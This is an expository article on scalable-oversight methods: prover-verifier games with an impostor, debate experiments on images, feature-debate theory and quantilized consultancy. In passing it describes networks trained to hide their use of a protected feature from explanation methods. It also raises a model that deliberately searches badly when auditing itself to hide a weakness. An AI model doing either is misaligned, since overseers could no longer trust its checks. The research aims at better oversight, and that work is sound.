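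The measured precision never fell below the bound. The two were close when Merlin could show many pixels, but the bound was far lower when he could show only a few. One reason is that Arthur tended to stop recognizing one of the two digits while still recognizing the other. If Arthur recognizes 95% of 6s but only 40% of 9s, ε_c is 0.6, so the bound can't exceed 0.4 however informative the pixels are. The guarantee is therefore weakest for verifiers with a small budget. Wäldchen and colleagues take the results as evidence that κ and α cause little trouble here, but that evidence is also weaker for small budgets, since a loose bound would hold even if κ were fairly large.

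They also trained Merlin and Arthur on five digits with and without Morgana. Without Morgana, the two agents used a code, so Arthur made few errors even with very few pixels. Training with Morgana eliminated the code, and errors rose when the pixel budget was small.

The second experiment used census records. Arthur had to accept men and reject women, like an employer with a discriminatory hiring rule. Merlin could show one feature of each person, and a penalty β discouraged Merlin from showing "sex".

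| Weight on soundness (γ) | Penalty (β) | What Merlin showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Sex | Arthur discriminated successfully |
| 0 | 3.5 | Education or weekly working hours, as a code for sex | Arthur discriminated successfully, but Morgana could exploit the code |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Sex, despite the penalty | Arthur discriminated successfully |
| 0.67 | 10 | Other features | Arthur was right only 45% of the time |

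Once training enforced soundness, Merlin could not both hide the discrimination and keep it working. By contrast, Wäldchen and colleagues successfully trained ordinary networks to hide their use of "sex" from six standard explanation methods. The explanations gave the feature little weight, even though each network still identified a person's sex more than 98% of the time.

The first version of the census test left out marital status and family relationship, which are closely linked to sex. With these included and a penalty of 10, Merlin mostly showed the relationship feature and Arthur was right 71% of the time. Morgana can't stop this, because "husband" is evidence that someone is a man. Soundness makes the evidence visible, but people still have to decide whether it is acceptable.

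### Does the impostor search as well as the helper?

The bound depends on α, so it is only useful if Morgana is roughly as good as Merlin at finding convincing evidence. A weak Morgana makes Arthur look sound because it fails to find Arthur's weaknesses. Suppose κ and *B* are 1, the completeness error is 5% and the measured soundness error is 2%. If Morgana searches as well as Merlin, precision is at least 0.93, which guarantees 0.63 bits about the class. With α = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.78, or 0.23 bits. With α = 0.01, it falls to 0.27, which guarantees no information about the class.

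Morgana can be much weaker than Merlin even if both use the same algorithm. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example in which each image in the first class has only *k* non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number. Each has a partner in the second class with the same *k* pixels among many others. Merlin shows the *k* pixels for the first class and any *k* + 1 non-zero pixels for the second. Arthur checks the sum or counts the pixels, and is always right.

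The *k* pixels appear equally often in both classes, so they are not evidence for the first class. But to exploit this, Morgana has to find *k* pixels with the right sum in a crowded image. This is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. With 784 pixels and *k* = 4, there are about 16 billion possible sets. If only one set works, a Morgana that tries a million at random will find it in about one of every 16,000 images, so Arthur will appear almost perfectly sound.

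Wäldchen and colleagues expect real data to be less extreme, but their experiments show that the balance between Merlin and Morgana can shift. When Merlin was a network and Morgana searched each test image directly, Morgana had the advantage and the bound was too pessimistic. When Morgana was also a network, its training could break down once Arthur became hard to fool, and it then took time to find any new weakness. Morgana's learning rate was also a hundredth of Merlin's. That doesn't prove that Morgana was weaker, but two networks with the same design may not search equally well.

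A more direct test is to freeze the verifier after training and give the dishonest side more resources. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) did this with a single prover that always argues for the same answer, right or wrong, like the advocate in the previous section. In one task, each image was a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign, and the verifier had to identify the plus sign's colour. The verifier could look at only part of the image, so the prover told it where to look.

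Anil and colleagues then attacked the frozen verifier by training the prover further and by optimizing its messages directly for each image. The verifier still accepted every true claim. It rejected all false claims from the improved prover and about 99% of those backed by optimized messages. A verifier trained with a purely helpful prover also accepted every true claim, but rejected no false ones. (Anil and colleagues label these rejection rates "precision" but elsewhere call them "specificity". The second term fits, because a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero.) Anil and colleagues acknowledge that hard-to-find false proofs might still exist.

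They also studied which side should choose its strategy first:

- If the prover commits first, it does best to send messages that reveal nothing about the answer.
- If the verifier sees the case before choosing its rule, it can choose a rule that simply outputs the right answer for that case, without learning to check anything.
- If both choose at the same time, before seeing the case, they may learn a sound method of checking, but they can also get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover.
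- If the verifier commits to a rule before seeing the case and the prover responds, every equilibrium is a complete and sound method of checking.

Glazer and Rubinstein's listener, who announces a rule before the speaker talks, is in the last position. The result assumes that a perfect method of checking exists. Wäldchen and colleagues object that often no such method exists when the verifier can see only a few features. Their bound requires neither a perfect method nor an equilibrium, so they can apply it to whatever the agents have learned so far.

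They also propose that regulators could audit commercial classifiers with their own Morgana. This works only if the regulator's Morgana searches as well as the company's Merlin. In scalable oversight, that may be the hardest condition to meet, because Merlin is the stronger model. The overseer could ask the same model to play Morgana, but the model could deliberately search badly to hide a weakness.

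Another option is to require soundness against every possible prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes "self-proving models", which must convince a fixed, hand-written verifier of each answer. The guarantee doesn't depend on how well anyone searched for attacks, but somebody has to know how to write such a verifier for the task.

### Larger images and language models

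Choosing individual pixels works poorly on complex images. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) first scores each image against a fixed vocabulary of concepts, such as words for objects. Merlin and Morgana then choose 32 of these scores to show Arthur. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are standard photograph collections with 100 and 1,000 classes.

| Data | Evidence | Completeness | Soundness |
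|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Pixels | 15.3% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Concepts | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Pixels | 35.1% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | Concepts | 67.0% | 99.9% |

Soundness means little alone, as the pixel results show, because an Arthur that always answered "don't know" would have 100% soundness. The soundness figures also count only the attacks that the trained Morgana found. Turan and colleagues note that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data. They treat the theory as motivation for their method and don't calculate the bound.

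They also tested what happens when irrelevant features predict the class in the training data, as when grey cubes appear mostly with one class. Morgana can't exploit such a link if the other classes contain no grey cubes. On one dataset, the accuracy of a classifier trained with Merlin and Morgana fell from 99.4% on images with the misleading link to 94.2% on images without it. A similar classifier trained without them did slightly better on the second set, at 95.0%. When 1% of the training images lacked the link, the order reversed, with 97.1% for the first classifier and 94.8% for the second. An impostor seems to need at least a few counterexamples in the training data.

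*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Arthur is the language model. Merlin hides parts of the text to make the right answer more likely, and Morgana hides parts to make a wrong answer more likely. Arthur trains on the original text and both altered versions. For Morgana's version, the training targets are the right answer and a refusal, weighted equally, so Arthur learns to refuse without anyone labelling questions as unanswerable.

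They tested three small models, with one to four billion parameters, on three sets of questions. On Morgana's texts, the rate of wrong answers was 25 to 60 percentage points lower than with the original models and 2 to 50 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, so in some cases most of the benefit came from fine-tuning itself. Accuracy on the original texts matched that of ordinary fine-tuning.

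Both selectors use the same search so that they are equally strong. The search hides one word or sentence at a time, measures the effect on Arthur's answer, and then hides the pieces with the largest effects. This is fast, but it can miss pieces that mislead only in combination. A stronger attacker could find those, so training with equally strong selectors doesn't show how well Arthur would perform against such an attacker.

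Deiseroth and colleagues also calculate how much information the text provides about the answer, but their formula leaves out κ and α. In their example, 90% completeness and 90% soundness guarantee 0.28 bits. The fish-and-fruit dataset with *n* = 9 has these scores, but its evidence contains no information at face value. The guarantees they report, at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for questions that Arthur already answers correctly, therefore depend on κ and α being close to 1.

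With language models, an impostor may also have to solve the question before arguing for a wrong answer, since otherwise it might argue for the right one by accident. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) removes this need by giving the impostor the right answer. One model solves the problem, a "faithful translator" turns its solution into a proof that the verifier can check, and a "sneaky translator" writes a convincing proof of a wrong answer. As in Anil and colleagues' analysis, the verifier commits first, which guarantees complete and sound checking at equilibrium.

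Even a well-designed exchange can't make up for a verifier that doesn't understand the evidence. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model questions another before accepting or rejecting its answer, with no extra training for either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the answers the verifier accepted were barely more accurate than those it rejected. According to the paper, the verifier didn't know enough to tell a good argument from a bad one.

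## Two opponents take turns revealing features

Arthur, the verifier in the previous section, sees evidence from one selector at a time. In a debate, each selector can respond to the other. Irving and colleagues wanted agents to debate in ordinary language, but the language models of 2018 weren't good enough, so they tested the idea on handwritten digits, with single pixels as the only arguments.

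### The 2018 experiment

Irving and colleagues first trained the verifier, a small neural network, to name a digit from six nonzero pixels (pixels that contain part of the digit) chosen at random. It was right on 59.4% of test images. A second verifier, trained on four pixels, was right on 48.2%. They then froze both verifiers and had two agents play a game:

1. Both agents see the whole image. One must argue for the true digit, and the other must argue for a wrong one.
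2. Each agent states its digit.
3. They take turns revealing one nonzero pixel until the verifier has six (or four).
4. The verifier scores the digits on the revealed pixels, and the agent whose digit has the higher score wins. The scores of the other eight digits don't count.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, the image shows a 5 and the liar says it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which would fit a 6. The honest agent then reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none, and the verifier chooses 5.

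The agents were search programs and did no learning. Before each move, each agent played out 10,000 continuations and used the frozen verifier to judge the winner of each. It favored moves that had worked well so far or that it had rarely tried, and then played the move it had tried most often. The agents could therefore predict the verifier's reactions almost perfectly, as very capable agents might.

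In the full proposal, agents choose their own answers and may both tell the truth. The researchers fixed the roles in the experiment to test whether telling the truth is a winning strategy. For each image, the liar defended each of the nine wrong digits in a separate game, and the image counted as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies won. If the honest agent beats all nine, an agent trying to win should commit to the truth. The honest agent's win rate therefore helps estimate how accurate the agents' answers would be, as well as how accurate the verifier is.

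In a second version, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit. It won if any wrong digit ended up with the highest of the ten scores. The honest agent's win rates were:

| Pixels | Who moves first | Liar may change its lie | Liar must commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (48.2% with random pixels) | Honest agent | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 (59.4% with random pixels) | Honest agent | 67.4% | 87.4% |
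| | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment made a large difference, especially with four pixels. If the liar doesn't commit to a digit, the honest agent has to put the true digit ahead of all nine rivals at once, using only two or three pixels of its own. Once the liar has committed, the honest agent has to beat only that digit, and can use different pixels against a 6 than against an 8. The liar can still pick the most promising lie, but can't switch to another after seeing the honest agent's pixels.

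Moving second also helps, because the second agent makes the last move after seeing all of its opponent's pixels. Irving and colleagues argue that moving second is never worse under perfect play. If an agent can force a win by moving first, it can use the same strategy when it moves second and treat the opponent's opening pixel as an early reply. This works because the verifier sees only the final set of pixels, not the order in which they were revealed.

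When the liar did not have to commit to one wrong digit, moving second raised the honest agent's win rate by 17 percentage points with four pixels and 14 with six. The gain was only 3 points when the liar had to commit. The difference probably arises because an uncommitted liar can use the last pixel to support whichever wrong digit is closest to winning.

### What the comparison with random pixels leaves open

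The best-known result, the rise from 59.4% to 88.9%, compares two different tasks. The verifier chooses among ten digits when it sees random pixels, but between only two in a debate with commitment. The liar gets nine attempts, one for each wrong digit, which partly offsets the easier choice. If the same random pixels decided all nine games, the honest agent would win them all exactly when the true digit had the highest of the ten scores. The games without commitment are easier to compare with the baseline because all ten digits compete in both, and in these games debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 74.4% and from 48.2% to 59.7%.

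Irving and colleagues suggest that an image usually contains more pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie, so a selection in which an honest player chooses half the pixels beats a random one. But they didn't test a lone advocate that chooses all the pixels, so the gains over random selection don't show whether the opponent improved the evidence or made it worse. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* adds this comparison, which the next section describes.

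The liar succeeded mostly when it claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because the agents could reveal only nonzero pixels. The best proof that a 5 is not an 8 is an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the honest agent couldn't show one.

### A theory of revealing features

Kovařík and Carey model the pixel game mathematically and call their model "feature debate". The world consists of features with values between 0 and 1. The question is about a quantity *f*, also between 0 and 1, that depends on the features. If the question is whether a claim is true, *f* is 1 for true and 0 for false.

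Two debaters see all the features and give answers *a*₁ and *a*₂. Chance decides who starts, and they take turns until each has revealed *N* features. The verifier's estimate *e* is then the average value of *f* over all the worlds that fit the revealed features. The first debater's score is

|*e* − *a*₂| − |*e* − *a*₁|,

and the other debater's score is the negative of this. Each debater therefore wants the estimate to be close to its own answer and far from its opponent's. The verifier is naive, because it treats the features as if chance had selected them.

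Once the debaters have given different answers, one tries to push the estimate up and the other tries to push it down. Let *low* be the final estimate if the debater pushing down moves last, and *high* the final estimate if the debater pushing up moves last. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers are exactly those between *low* and *high*. The largest possible error under best play is therefore the distance from the truth to *low* or *high*, whichever is further away.

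This suggests checking how much the result depends on who goes first. If *low* is 0.2 and *high* is 0.8, some of the best answers are wrong by at least 0.3, whatever the truth is. A large effect of move order is therefore a bad sign, as in the 2018 games without commitment. But a small effect doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both orders can lead to the same wrong estimate.

The true answer always wins if *f* depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. This is no longer guaranteed if *f* depends on *N* + 1 features, and Kovařík and Carey construct such questions with the largest possible error.

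### Questions on which debate misleads

Some questions require much more evidence from one side than from the other. Suppose the claim is that all ten bolts in a machine are sound, each bolt is sound with probability 1/2, and each debater has five turns. The claim is true. The supporter shows five sound bolts, while the critic uses its turns on irrelevant features such as the colour of the paint. The naive verifier gives the claim a probability of 1/32, so the critic wins regardless of the order of moves.

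A less naive verifier would reach the right verdict. The critic had five chances to show a faulty bolt, and showing one would have won. Since it showed none, there are probably no faulty bolts.

On other questions, the verifier learns nothing useful until every feature is revealed. Suppose the claim is that an odd number of the ten bolts are faulty. As long as one bolt is hidden, the verifier's estimate stays at 1/2. Either debater can therefore keep the debate's result at 1/2 by not revealing its share of the bolts, although the truth is always 0 or 1.

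If faults are rare, the verifier can also keep reversing its answer while being confident each time. Suppose each bolt has a 1% chance of being faulty, and all ten happen to be faulty. After seeing one faulty bolt, the verifier is 92% sure that the number of faulty bolts is odd, because it expects no more faults. After a second, the probability drops to 7%, and after a third it rises to 93%, so the opponent who moves last wins.

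A dishonest debater can also stall. Suppose a contract is invalid without a certain signature, unless an annex supplies it. The critic reveals that the signature is missing, and the supporter must use a turn revealing the annex. The verifier is then back where it started, with less of its budget left. If the supporter needs *k* features to explain away one objection, it needs *k* turns to answer each of the critic's turns.

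### Evidence that adds up

Debate is more predictable when the features are independent of each other once we know whether the claim is true. Each feature then has a fixed strength in bits, equal to the base-2 logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The verifier adds the strengths of the revealed features to the logarithm of the prior odds. Each debater does best to reveal the *N* strongest features on its own side, whatever the other reveals. Move order therefore has no effect, and each debater has only one best choice. If the debaters reveal their strongest features first, the verifier can stop once the debater who is behind couldn't catch up even if all its remaining features were as strong as its last one.

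The remaining error comes from evidence the debaters don't have enough turns to show, and it can be large. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and has 20 features of 1 bit each in its favour and three features of 4 bits each against it. All the evidence favours the claim by 20 − 12 = 8 bits, or 256 to 1. But with three turns each, the supporter can show only 3 bits while the critic shows all 12, so the verifier ends up 9 bits against the claim, or 512 to 1. The supporter needs 13 turns to pull ahead, even if the critic shows only irrelevant features after its third turn.

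Six features drawn at random from these 23 would favour the claim 84% of the time. A short debate helps the side with a few strong points, so a claim that rests on many small pieces of evidence can do better with random checks.

Kovařík and Carey also study a verifier that can't take in a whole feature at once. Each turn reveals only the next binary digit of one feature. The number 0.75, for example, is 0.11 in binary, so the first digit shows that the value is at least 1/2 and the next that it is at least 3/4. They assume that the features become steadily less important, so that feature *i* can change *f* by at most *L*/2^i. The error is then at most

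*L* / 2^⌊√*N*⌋,

where ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. With *L* = 1, this is 1/8 after nine turns each and 1/16 after sixteen.

The proof needs only one cooperative debater. This debater can narrow down *f*, whatever its opponent does, by revealing more digits of the more important features. The result shows that a debate can come close to the truth long before the verifier knows everything, but it depends on a few features mattering far more than the rest. The pixels in an image of a digit don't have such a clear order of importance.

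### The ten bits again

In the example from the first section, six of ten hidden bits are ones if the claim is true and four are ones if it is false. Suppose the supporter and the critic can only reveal bits. The supporter shows ones and the critic shows zeros, so after eight looks the verifier has seen four of each, whether the claim is true or false. The verifier can first tell the difference at the ninth look. If it is the supporter's turn, the supporter can show a fifth one only if the claim is true. If it is the critic's turn, the critic can show a fifth zero only if the claim is false.

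A helper or an advocate can prove a true claim much sooner, since revealing five ones is enough. The table gives the verifier's accuracy if it knows who selected the bits and accounts for it.

| Looks | Random bits | Advocate for the claim | Two opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 74% | 100% | 50% |
| 7 | 83% | 100% | 50% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each opponent cancels out what the other shows, so debate is never better than random selection here, and it is no better than guessing when the opponents reveal fewer than nine features in total.

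The limit on what each opponent can show is crucial. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) studies opponents without this limit, who can each design any test they like, as the prosecutor in an earlier section could. Their game always has an equilibrium in which they reveal the whole truth, and under mild conditions they do so in every equilibrium. If either side could show the total number of ones in a single turn, the side whose claim was true would do so.

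### What a reply reveals

The opponents in the ten-bit example can show any bit they like as long as it supports them. A verifier can learn more by announcing in advance which replies will count. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, demonstrate this with five facts, each of which supports one of two sides. The right verdict goes to the side with at least three facts. The verifier can hear only two arguments, and each argument reveals one fact that supports the speaker. There are 32 possible cases, and the best rules for the verifier make the following numbers of mistakes:

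| Procedure | Mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One side shows any two facts in its favour and wins | 10 |
| Both sides show one fact at the same time | 5 |
| One side shows two facts from an approved list of pairs | 4 |
| One side shows a fact and the other replies | 3 |

Two facts drawn at random would also lead to 10 mistakes on average. In the third procedure, the speaker wins by showing any two of facts 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5. A side with three facts in its favour can always do this, but a side with only two often can't.

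In the best procedure, the supporter shows one fact and the critic wins only if it can give a suitable reply:

| Supporter shows | Critic must show |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

Suppose the supporter shows fact 1 and the critic replies with fact 3. The critic would have shown fact 2 if it could, so the verifier can infer that fact 2 also favours the supporter. The supporter then needs only one of the two remaining facts and is right with probability 3/4, even though the two facts shown are evenly split.

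Oddly, under this rule, neither fact 1 nor fact 3 is a good reply to the other. All five facts are equally informative, but the strength of a reply depends on which fact it answers. People seem to have some sense of this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine arguing about which of two television channels is better. The opponent has cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the student can reply with a favourable report on either Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% chose Wednesday. A listener might infer from a reply about Thursday that Wednesday's report was unfavourable.

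The advantage over a lone speaker is small, and it depends on the verifier using exactly the right rule. If the verifier doesn't announce a rule, one natural outcome is that the supporter shows the first fact in its favour and the critic replies with the next fact in its own. The verifier then makes seven mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein also consider rules that are easy to state. In their example, the facts are about five cities, some of them in the Far East. If the critic has to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East, the verifier again makes seven mistakes. Under an equally simple rule that requires a lone speaker to show two cities from the same group, the verifier makes only four.

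### Testing which side has more to show

The same idea can work with more evidence. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually helped or harmed productivity. One economist has 32 historical examples and the opposing economist has eight, but the politician has time to check only four from each. Both economists can supply four, so the politician learns nothing from the fact that they do.

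However, the economist with 32 examples has 35,960 ways to choose four, while the other has only 70. The politician can therefore announce a random ranking of all possible sets of four, with separate places in the ranking for each economist. Each economist submits their highest-ranked set, and the higher rank wins. The ranking is unrelated to wages, but the economist with more sets to choose from is more likely to have the highest-ranked one. The wrong economist wins with probability 70/(35,960 + 70), or about 0.2%.

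If each economist knows which examples the other has, the politician can do even better. The politician marks a small share of the sets at random, prefers marked sets to unmarked ones, and decides at random in advance which marked set beats which. The economist with more examples will usually have a marked set that beats everything the other can submit. Heckett and Conitzer prove that this rule can make the politician right at least 99.99% of the time.

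Ranking also improves debate in the ten-bit example. If each side reveals three bits, the side with the truth can choose them from six suitable bits in 20 ways, while the other side has only four suitable bits and can choose three in 4 ways. The verifier is therefore right with probability 20/24, or 83%, instead of 50%.

A lone advocate can face a similar test. The verifier marks some sets of positions at random in advance, and accepts the claim only if the advocate can show ones in all the positions of a marked set. With the best share of marked sets, the average accuracies are:

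| Total looks | Random bits | Two opponents, ranked sets | Lone advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 66% |
| 4 | 67% | 71% | 88% |
| 6 | 74% | 83% | 100% |
| 8 | 83% | 94% | 100% |

(With six or more looks, the advocate can simply show five ones.)

Debate now beats random selection with four or more looks, but the lone advocate still does better because the verifier doesn't have to use half its looks on the critic's bits. These rules also measure only how much evidence each side has. That would favour the right side in the earlier example with 20 weak features and three strong ones, but it would favour the wrong side if a few decisive facts determined the truth.

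The verifier must also be able to design the rule and stick to it. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether a rule without errors exists is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. The politician's rule, written out in full, would be a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. With random marking, the verifier doesn't have to search for a perfect rule, but the agents still have to work out their best response.

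## Random, one-sided and opposed selection compared on images with equal budgets

In the ten-bit example, a lone advocate's evidence was more informative than that of two opponents. The 2026 follow-up to the 2018 pixel experiment tests whether this also holds for images. In every procedure the verifier sees 4 of an image's 36 cells, and the procedures differ mainly in who picks them.

The images are handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). Each set has ten classes, so a random guess is right 10% of the time. A mask is a choice of four cells, and there are 58,905 possible masks.

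The researchers also made a "whitened" version of each set. In ordinary images, the brightness of a single spot can reveal a lot about the class, since the centre is bright in most 1s and dark in most 0s. Whitening transforms the images of each class so that every pixel has the same average in all ten classes and no two pixels are correlated. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values then does no better than guessing, so the verifier has to rely on subtler patterns. But whitening depends on each image's true class and may leave traces of it. A network that sees whole images correctly classifies 90.5% of the raw clothing pictures and 97.0% of the whitened ones.

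### Results with a frozen verifier

The researchers trained a small image classifier, the verifier, on random masks and froze it. With one random mask, it classified 60.6% of raw digits correctly. When a helper instead chose the mask that made the verifier most confident in the answer of a network that saw whole images, it classified 99.2% correctly.

Four cells are therefore enough to convince a weak verifier of the right answer. But with 58,905 masks to choose from, one may also convince it of a wrong answer, so a convincing mask isn't necessarily good evidence.

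In consultancy, a single agent searches every class and mask and picks the pair that gives the verifier the highest confidence. In debate, the first agent commits to a class, and then each agent reveals two cells, either both at once (two turns) or one at a time, alternating with the other agent (four turns). The opponent picks cells that lower the verifier's confidence in the first agent's class, whether or not that class is right, and doesn't defend a class of its own. Both agents search every possible continuation, so the first agent commits to the class in which the verifier stays most confident after the opponent's best replies.

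The table compares answer accuracy under these procedures with three reference points. "One random mask" and "whole image" give the accuracy of a classifier with that input. "Average over all masks" averages the verifier's probability for each class over all 58,905 masks and picks the class with the highest average.

| Images | One random mask | Average over all masks | Consultancy | Debate, two turns | Debate, four turns | Whole image |
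|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.59% | 93.53% | 90.44% | 95.25% | 95.30% | 99.24% |
| MNIST, whitened | 57.99% | 94.73% | 71.95% | 93.00% | 93.32% | 99.74% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.66% | 79.41% | 72.59% | 79.50% | 79.61% | 90.51% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 55.61% | 72.50% | 50.62% | 73.30% | 73.56% | 97.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.30% | 49.09% | 40.86% | 47.84% | 47.83% | 70.88% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.04% | 44.35% | 31.53% | 40.34% | 40.33% | 69.62% |

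Debate beat consultancy on all six sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points. On whitened clothing, the consultant's answers were less accurate than the verifier's guesses from one random mask, although the consultant could see the whole picture. Comparing only these two procedures would make debate look clearly successful.

But debate did no better than the average over random masks on three of the six sets, and only slightly better on the others. All the procedures also fell well short of the achievable accuracy, especially on the photographs.

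In debate, the verifier's verdicts were less accurate than the first agent's answers. On whitened digits with two turns, the verifier was right 72.8% of the time and the first agent 93.0%. An opponent chose half of the cells to make the first agent's class look wrong, although that class was usually right.

### What the average over all masks costs

The average takes 58,905 runs of the verifier for each image, and together the masks cover every cell, so it is not a verdict from four cells. A few hundred masks give almost the same result. In a later run on whitened clothing, which used a somewhat different verifier, 256 random masks gave 64.4% and all the masks gave 64.6%. But even 256 masks would almost certainly cover every cell, so anyone who can look at that many could look at the whole image instead.

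Training the strong model with random masks requires much less work from the verifier. Suppose the model commits to a digit, four cells are then drawn at random, and the model's reward is the verifier's confidence in that digit. The model doesn't know which cells will be drawn, so its best answer is the digit with the highest average confidence across masks. The verifier sees only four cells per claim and would be right 60.6% of the time by itself, but the model has an incentive to give answers that are right 93.5% of the time. To find these answers, the model has to work out what the verifier would conclude from thousands of masks, or learn this gradually from its rewards.

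Random evidence does much better here than the 2018 comparison suggested, because that comparison used only the verifier's accuracy on single random draws.

Random selection depends on random cells favouring the truth on average, as they mostly do in these images. The researchers doubt that this holds in general. Random lines from a book, for instance, will rarely help answer a specific question about it. If the few that seem relevant tend to support the wrong answer, averaging over more of them won't help.

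### Reducing how hard the agents optimize

To find out why consultancy did so badly, the researchers varied the agents' strength with quantilizers, an idea by Jessica Taylor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes the idea. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, ranks those actions by expected score, and picks one at random from the top share, say the top 10%. An ordinary optimizer takes the action with the highest expected score.

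Quantilizing limits how much damage a flaw in the score can do. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% can't make any action more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most ten times as high. If six of the 58,905 masks are badly misleading, a random draw hits one about once in 10,000 images. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% hits one at most about once in 1,000 images, but a full optimizer may choose one every time.

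The consultant in the experiment works as follows, where *m* is the number of masks it draws from:

1. For each class, rank all masks by the verifier's confidence in that class.
2. Average the confidence over the top *m* masks.
3. Commit to the class with the highest average.
4. Show the verifier a random mask from the top *m* for that class.

With *m* = 1, this is the full-strength consultant. With *m* = 58,905, it shows random cells and commits to the class that wins the average over all masks. The researchers did not randomize the choice of class because that would have mixed random labels into the answers.

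A small example shows why a stronger consultant can give worse answers. Suppose an image shows a 7 and there are only five masks:

| Mask | Confidence in 7 (true) | Confidence in 9 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

At full strength, the consultant compares 0.80 for "7" with 0.95 for "9" and chooses "9". It chooses "7" if it has to average its best two masks (0.78 against 0.60) or all five (0.59 against 0.33). The verifier's one bad mistake therefore changes the consultant's choice only when the consultant can be sure of using it.

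The results fit this explanation. As the consultant became stronger, its answer accuracy fell almost steadily on all six sets. The total drop ranged from 3.1 points on raw digits to 22.8 points on whitened digits. Accuracy was never more than 0.17 points higher than with random masks, whatever the consultant's strength.

Debate held steady, ending at full strength between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the average over all masks. The first agent controls only two of the four cells, so it can't impose a particular misleading mask. To defend a false "9", it needs two cells that keep the verifier's confidence high whichever of the 561 possible pairs the opponent adds. Few of the verifier's mistakes are likely to persist across all those pairs.

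On raw digits, verifier accuracy rose from 60.6% to 90.4% as the consultant went from random to full strength, while the consultant's answers got worse. On the other five sets, verifier accuracy rose at first, because a somewhat stronger consultant shows clearer evidence, then fell towards the end. On whitened clothing, it rose from 55.6% to a peak of 63.2%, then fell to 50.6%. An overseer who tracked only verifier accuracy would therefore have let the consultant optimize too hard.

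An opponent stronger than the first agent usually made the first agent's answers slightly more accurate but the verifier's verdicts less accurate. A stronger first agent made the verdicts more accurate.

When each procedure uses its best strength, with both debaters equally strong, the differences between procedures almost disappear. Debate's best answer accuracy exceeded the average over all masks by 2.9 points on whitened clothing, 1.9 points on raw digits, and less than one point on each of the other four sets. Consultancy's best answer accuracy was essentially the same as that average. Consultancy's best verifier accuracy was higher than debate's on four of the six sets.

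Reducing optimization is therefore an alternative to adding an opponent here, but it has limits. MIRI notes that quantilizers depend strongly on the base distribution and can behave badly in repeated games. The bounds multiply over the moves of a debate, so an agent that picks each of two moves from the top 10% can make a particular pair of moves up to 100 times as likely as under random play. The quantilized agents in the experiment also predict each other's later moves perfectly, so they aren't a realistic model of a less capable debater.

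### Training the verifier on selected cells

A frozen verifier treats every mask as a random draw. In the second half of the study, the researchers trained a separate verifier for each procedure, so that it could learn how the agents choose cells. Each training step has three parts:

1. The agents look for their best moves against the current verifier.
2. The verifier sees the resulting four cells.
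3. The researchers adjust the verifier to give the true class a higher probability on those cells.

The agents have no parameters of their own. They search again at each step, so they respond immediately to any change in the verifier.

An exhaustive search at every step would be too slow, so each procedure had a budget of 1,296 candidate selections per image. The consultant scored 1,296 random masks. In two-turn debate, the first agent considered 36 pairs of cells with 36 possible replies to each (36² = 1,296). In four-turn debate, each agent considered six cells per turn (6⁴ = 1,296).

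The researchers compared three ways to score debates. Suppose the revealed cells make the verifier 60% confident in 7, 30% in 1 and 10% in 9, and the first agent has said "7".

- With a critic only, the opponent names no class, and the first agent scores 0.6.
- With an early rival, the opponent names a class before anyone shows any cells, and the first agent scores the difference. If the opponent said "1", this is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The opponent may also say "7", and then the score is 0.
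- With a late rival, the opponent names a class after seeing all the cells. It does best to name whichever class is ahead, so an agent that said "7" scores 0 and one that said "1" scores 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3.

The opponent tries to minimize the first agent's score. A late opponent can't cancel the contest in advance, so both agents still have a reason to choose their cells carefully.

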